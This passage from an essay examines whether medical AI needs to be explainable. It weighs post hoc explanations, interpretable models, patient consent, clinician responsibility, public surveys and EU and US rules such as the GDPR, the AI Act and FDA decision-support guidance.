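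This is a good answer to the charge of ersatz understanding, because researchers can test it. They could show doctors new cases and see whether the doctors who had read explanations predicted dose-AI's output better than those who hadn't. Asking doctors whether they understand is not enough. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose confidence in their understanding of AI outputs often didn't match their actual understanding.

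Babic and colleagues suggest letting doctors change a patient's details and see how the output changes, which could give them much the same knowledge as post hoc explanations are meant to. A doctor could enter a lower value for kidney function and watch the recommended dose fall, without relying on a second model that might misdescribe the first. The two sides therefore agree more than their titles suggest about what a doctor could usefully learn, but disagree about whether post hoc explanations are a good way to teach it.

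The claim about accuracy has modest support at best, because Haag reports only a small average gain. The claim about justification is stronger when an explanation points to entries in a patient's record rather than to pixels, a distinction Cinà and colleagues draw. If an explanation picks out high blood glucose, the doctor can check the measurement and cite it when she defends her decision. An explanation that highlights a bright patch on a scan gives her much less to check or cite.

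Most of the evidence against explanations comes from studies of images, so it doesn't refute this point about patient records. But meaningful variables aren't enough to prevent mistakes. In one of Khanna and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o's explanation discussed the patient's cholesterol and triglycerides, and explanations like this still misled students when the advice was wrong. However, these explanations argued for a drug rather than measuring how much each variable had affected the output. An experiment with explanations that do measure this, for both right and wrong predictions, would be a fairer test of Cinà and colleagues' view.

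### Help for the doctor and for the developer

A doctor has to decide about one patient, often within minutes, while a developer or auditor can collect explanations of thousands of outputs, look for a pattern and test it. Suppose an explanation identifies the real cause of an error only 30% of the time. A developer who tests each suggested cause will confirm a fault about once in every three tests, but a doctor who acts on the suggestion untested will be wrong 70% of the time.

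DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays to test what their heat maps suggested. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw similar clues but could not run such a test.

Many of the sceptics accept this use. Babic and colleagues say that researchers can generate testable ideas from several approximations of the same black box. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing models and finding bias. She thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) similarly argue in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* that physicians mainly need to know how far to trust a recommendation.

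A transparent model would not necessarily solve the doctor's problem. Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box. A readable model can still help experts who study it at length, as the asthma rule did, but seeing the formula doesn't ensure that a busy user will question the result.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine. For these decisions, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients competing for treatment should be able to know the rules in advance.

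## What patients, responsibility and the law require

Even if a hospital has tested a black box well enough for a doctor to reasonably believe its output, she still has to decide what to do for her patient. Durán and Jongsma defend black boxes as reliable, but hold that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for justified action.

One example is an algorithm that predicts whether a preterm baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it predicts a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects that are worth accepting only if the baby has the infection. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first.

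The doctors disagree about how much worse it is to delay treatment than to give needless antibiotics. Suppose that 20 of every 100 babies the algorithm flags would develop sepsis. Treating all 100 early spares 20 babies a delay and gives 80 babies antibiotics they don't need. If a delay is five times as bad as needless antibiotics, treating early is better, because 20 × 5 = 100 is more than 80. If it is only three times as bad, waiting is better, because 20 × 3 = 60 is less than 80. Even a complete account of the algorithm's calculation would not show which multiplier is right.

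### Values hidden in a recommendation

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that belief and action are hard to separate in medicine. Even a diagnostic program may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body, and a program that recommends chemotherapy may contain judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth. If nobody can examine the basis of the recommendation, the doctor and patient are unlikely to find and question those judgements. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine the patient's autonomy and informed consent.

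A good track record doesn't answer this objection. A program could pick the treatment with the longest survival every time and still give bad advice to someone who cares more about avoiding pain. But people can often find out what a program is meant to optimize without understanding its network, because the developers chose what to train it to predict and can disclose that choice. Disclosure works less well when the program was trained on past doctors' recommendations, since its output may reflect preferences that neither its developers nor those doctors stated.

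Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable algorithm may not stay reliable. They imagine one that has learned to suspect severe cancer when a patient's scan is unclear and she lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may begin to overstate the danger to people in that area. Some will have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them, and each operation will look like a success because the patient survives. They say that only randomised trials, not the indicators of computational reliabilism, can reveal such overtreatment.

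A reliabilist could fairly answer that a randomised trial is a form of validation and so is already on the list of indicators. But a trial that ended while the factory was open would be little evidence about patients who fell ill after it closed. Someone would have to repeat the trial, and would need a reason to. If the model were readable and gave points for the patient's address, a local doctor might provide that reason.

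Their other worry is that people trust automated advice too readily. They wonder whether transparency would offer some protection, but say it is an open empirical question whether black boxes make the problem worse. In a later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions, so the evidence that transparency would help is limited.

### Shared decisions and consent

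Bjerring and Busch make the fullest argument that opacity wrongs patients in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate and better informed than doctors. Doctors would then be obliged, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the system's, much as a general practitioner defers to a specialist about a scan.

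Bjerring and Busch argue that this obligation conflicts with shared decision-making, which in their view requires doctor and patient to reach a common understanding of how the symptoms relate to diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who follows a black box can't tell the patient why it recommended this treatment for these symptoms, so the patient can't weigh the reasons against their own concerns.

They object to the loss of understanding. They concede that doctor and patient can still discuss values, and that patients differ in how much they want to take part in such decisions. If a system's only goal is to eradicate a disease and its recommendation conflicts with what the patient cares about, doctor and patient can look for an alternative.

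How much understanding the patient loses depends on what else the doctor knows. She may not be able to say why a network gave a tumour a score of 0.9, but she may still be able to explain what the tumour is, how it might spread and what surgery would do. Bjerring and Busch's argument is strongest when the network's output is the only reason for her recommendation.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a system could impose its makers' values by ranking treatments according to how long patients live. But they attribute the harm to the lack of choice, not to opacity, and a readable program could impose the same ranking. They want systems to offer several suitable treatments, and either the system or the doctor to inform the patient about risks and side effects. The doctor should be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, but doesn't need to explain the algorithm. Gerdes similarly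 argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation, together with other measures, can provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, add that patients already consent to treatment without knowing what caused their illness. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and they reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. The paper cites an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

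They then pose a dilemma. If the doctor has other reasons for a treatment the AI recommends, she can explain those to the patient. If she has none, she can't judge whether the AI's explanation is any good, so she would be relying on the AI's track record anyway.

A doctor or patient who can't judge a whole recommendation may still be able to check part of it, which the dilemma leaves out. Suppose an explanation gives a penicillin allergy as the reason the system ruled out the usual drug. The patient may know that she has no such allergy, even if neither she nor her doctor could have worked out the best treatment. A list of the information the system used would often be enough to reveal this mistake, so the example supports disclosing inputs more than explaining calculations.

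### A scan, a ranking and a decision to stop

When a program marks a mammogram as suspicious, the usual next step is a biopsy. To decide whether to have one, the woman needs to know how often the program's alarms are false, what the biopsy involves and what she risks by refusing, and she seems to need nothing more. If she has the biopsy, a pathologist will examine the tissue, so nobody has to rely on the program for the final diagnosis.

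Hildt discusses networks that look for early Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and argues that it would be wrong to give a patient this diagnosis without explaining the medical details. But in the study she describes, researchers trained three networks, each more than 82% accurate, and the explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor who used one network's map of these regions to explain the diagnosis would be giving a reason that a similarly accurate network might not support. The doctor could explain the diagnosis better by going through the patient's memory tests and the course of the symptoms.

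A patient who is given a treatment ranking needs to know what it measures. Suppose 80% of patients who have treatment A are alive after five years, but 40% have severe and lasting side effects. For treatment B the figures are 76% and 10%. A system that ranks by survival puts A first. But B is the better choice for anyone who thinks the side effects are more than about 13% as bad as dying, because B leads to four more deaths per 100 patients but spares 30 people the side effects. The patient can make this choice if she has both sets of figures, but not if she sees only the ranking, even with a heat map to explain it.

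The system's makers also decide which outcomes to report. If they leave out pain, a patient who sees every available figure may still choose badly. A doctor who asks what matters to the patient could notice the omission, which is one reason to have that conversation even when the figures are excellent.

Opacity matters most when doctors are considering whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, point out that doctors may call treatment futile because they think it is very unlikely to work, that the patient's quality of life would be too poor, or that the resources would do more good elsewhere. Some doctors tell families that nothing can be done when the main reason is cost. Such concealment already contributes to disputes, so Prince and colleagues think a black box may be poorly suited to resolving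 them.

They don't rule out doctors using a black-box model, because a more accurate prognosis could help a family make a decision that fits the patient's values, which might outweigh the loss of transparency. They treat accuracy as necessary but not sufficient and insist that doctors or courts keep final responsibility.

Accuracy is also unusually hard to establish here, because a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system predicts death for 100 patients, ten of whom would have survived with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, all 100 die, and the system appears to have been right every time instead of 90 times. Training the system on these deaths would make it even more likely to predict death for similar patients. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients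 whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis.

Hildt describes an experimental program that recommends starting, continuing or withdrawing treatment. Its makers trained it on 69 difficult cases from clinical ethics committees. The program is a network of 21 labelled factors, such as the patient's preference and the likely benefit, and users can see how each affects the recommendation. In testing, it agreed with the ethicists in 75% of cases.

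Hildt thinks it would be utterly unacceptable for a program to say that withdrawing treatment is "morally right" without giving reasons. Many doctors seem to share her concern. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace the algorithm's steps. But even this readable program reports how much "autonomy" counted without defining the term, and its makers deliberately left out questions of justice. A family would still need a person to tell them whether the real reason for withdrawing treatment was the prognosis or a shortage of beds.

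### Whether a doctor can answer for a black box

Some opponents of black boxes argue that it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for advice she can't understand. She can't say why the advice seemed right if she follows it and the patient is harmed, or what was wrong with it if she rejects it. She may end up always following the machine to protect herself from lawsuits.

Durán and Jongsma reply that most doctors can't fully explain how an MRI scanner works either, but understand and control it well enough to be responsible for using it, including for mistakes. Blackman and Veerapen agree with the conclusion but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. The pair prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against everything else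 they know about the patient.

The guideline comparison also has a weakness. Expert opinion may be weak evidence, but it isn't opaque in the way a deep network is, because the experts who wrote a recommendation can publish their reasons and a doctor who disagrees can examine them.

A doctor can still be responsible for much of how she uses a tool without understanding the network. She can find out what the tool is for, how it performed on patients like hers, and whether its output fits the other evidence. If the instructions for a mammogram program warn that nobody has tested it on women with breast implants, a doctor who uses it on such a woman and accepts the all-clear is at fault. But if the program misses a cancer because of the way the hospital prints its labels, and no test had revealed this problem, it would be unfair to blame the doctor. Any blame would lie with the people who built,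 tested or bought the program, if they were careless.

Blackman and Veerapen likewise stress that good decisions can have bad outcomes, so doctors should be judged on whether they decided reasonably. They also quote the argument that experts in a court case would learn more from a system's training data, test results and approval documents than from a technical explanation of one output. But a doctor can decide reasonably only if she is free to disagree with the tool. If her hospital gives her 20 seconds per case and demands a written defence whenever she overrules it, much of the responsibility belongs to the hospital.

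### Autonomous black boxes

Blackman and Veerapen's article is mainly a review of this debate. They searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 papers that argued for or against the need for explanations in medical AI. The papers were divided, with no trend towards either side over the six years they covered.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude from these arguments that there is a compelling case against black boxes that make decisions without a clinician, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Patients should be able to understand and challenge decisions about their care. A clinician who decides with a black box's help can give her own reasons and reconsider the decision. Blackman and Veerapen criticize many papers for equating the use of an unexplained tool with leaving the decision to it.

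Their distinction depends on what the clinician does. If she approves every output within seconds, the patient can complain to her, but nobody has thought about the patient's case. Some autonomous tools still let patients challenge a result. An eye specialist examines everyone whom the screening program IDx-DR refers, and a patient it clears could ask for an ordinary eye examination. The case against autonomy is much stronger when nobody can reopen a system's decisions.

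Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance and may reduce it, because the set of all possible models includes every explainable one. This is true, but developers don't have access to the best possible model. They have to find a good one with limited data and time, and being able to read a model can help them do that, as it helped Rudin's team with New York's manholes.

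### What patients choose

Researchers have also asked members of the public what they would want. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two "citizens' juries" held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who broadly reflected the English population. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts, discussed four situations in which AI might make decisions, and voted on which of three systems should be used in each.

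| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, almost no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors strongly preferred accuracy to explanation in medicine but not elsewhere. Thirteen of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for a transplant patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. One group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls were drawn, though a patient still waiting for a kidney might disagree.

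The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes don't show how people would choose if the black box were only slightly better. If Rudin is right that interpretable models are often just as accurate, many patients would not face this choice.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a survey with a different ranking, in which Haggenmüller and colleagues asked dermatology patients to choose between AI systems that differed in several ways. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. About 42% of the patients said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decisions.

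The two results may be compatible. In surveys of this kind, the weight people give to accuracy depends on how much it varies between the options. A patient might ignore the difference between 94% and 95% but care greatly about the difference between a system worse than a specialist and one that is better. The jurors were choosing between systems that were less accurate than human experts and systems that were more accurate.

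*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) tested what else might reassure people by asking 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system would diagnose a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the system was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present raised the likelihood by 18.4 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised it by 11.1.

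The visits did not differ in whether the AI's output came with an explanation, so the survey can't show how much people would value one. It does support the view that patients want to know about a tool's performance and oversight. But what most people prefer doesn't settle what a doctor owes a particular patient, who may want reasons.

### European law

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers at least decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As van der Veer and colleagues note, the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, a non-binding introductory passage.

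In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled whether people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

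Article 15 therefore requires an explanation of the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model. A lender could rerun a black box with a different income for the customer and report whether the result changed. It is less clear what a hospital could usefully say about an X-ray, since telling a patient that different pixels would have changed the result explains very little.

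If a doctor genuinely makes the decision, this part of Article 15 may not apply. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The rule might therefore still apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a score, even if they sign the form.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices:

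- **Article 13** requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must describe any features that help to explain the output only "where applicable". This is mainly a duty to provide information on performance and use.
- **Article 14** requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. It doesn't require an explanation of the network's calculation.
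- **Article 86** gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role in it and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers only systems on one list in the Act, so it leaves out most software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The list does include systems that classify emergency calls, such as the one in Copenhagen. If a dispatcher failed to recognise a cardiac arrest, she might explain that the system had given no warning and that the caller had said the patient was breathing. That would describe the system's role and her main reason, even though nobody could say why the network had not raised an alert.

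Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but the right it grants depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk.

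### American law

American law requires reasons for some decisions outside medicine. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses someone a loan must give specific reasons. The FDA's rules instead make an explanation a condition for medical software to avoid regulation as a medical device.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, interprets an exemption that Congress created in 2016. To qualify, software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The guidance recommends describing the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of its validation. This explanation needn't include every step of the calculation.

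A black box that can't meet this condition can still be legal, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so a program like CheXNet would be a device however well its makers explained it.
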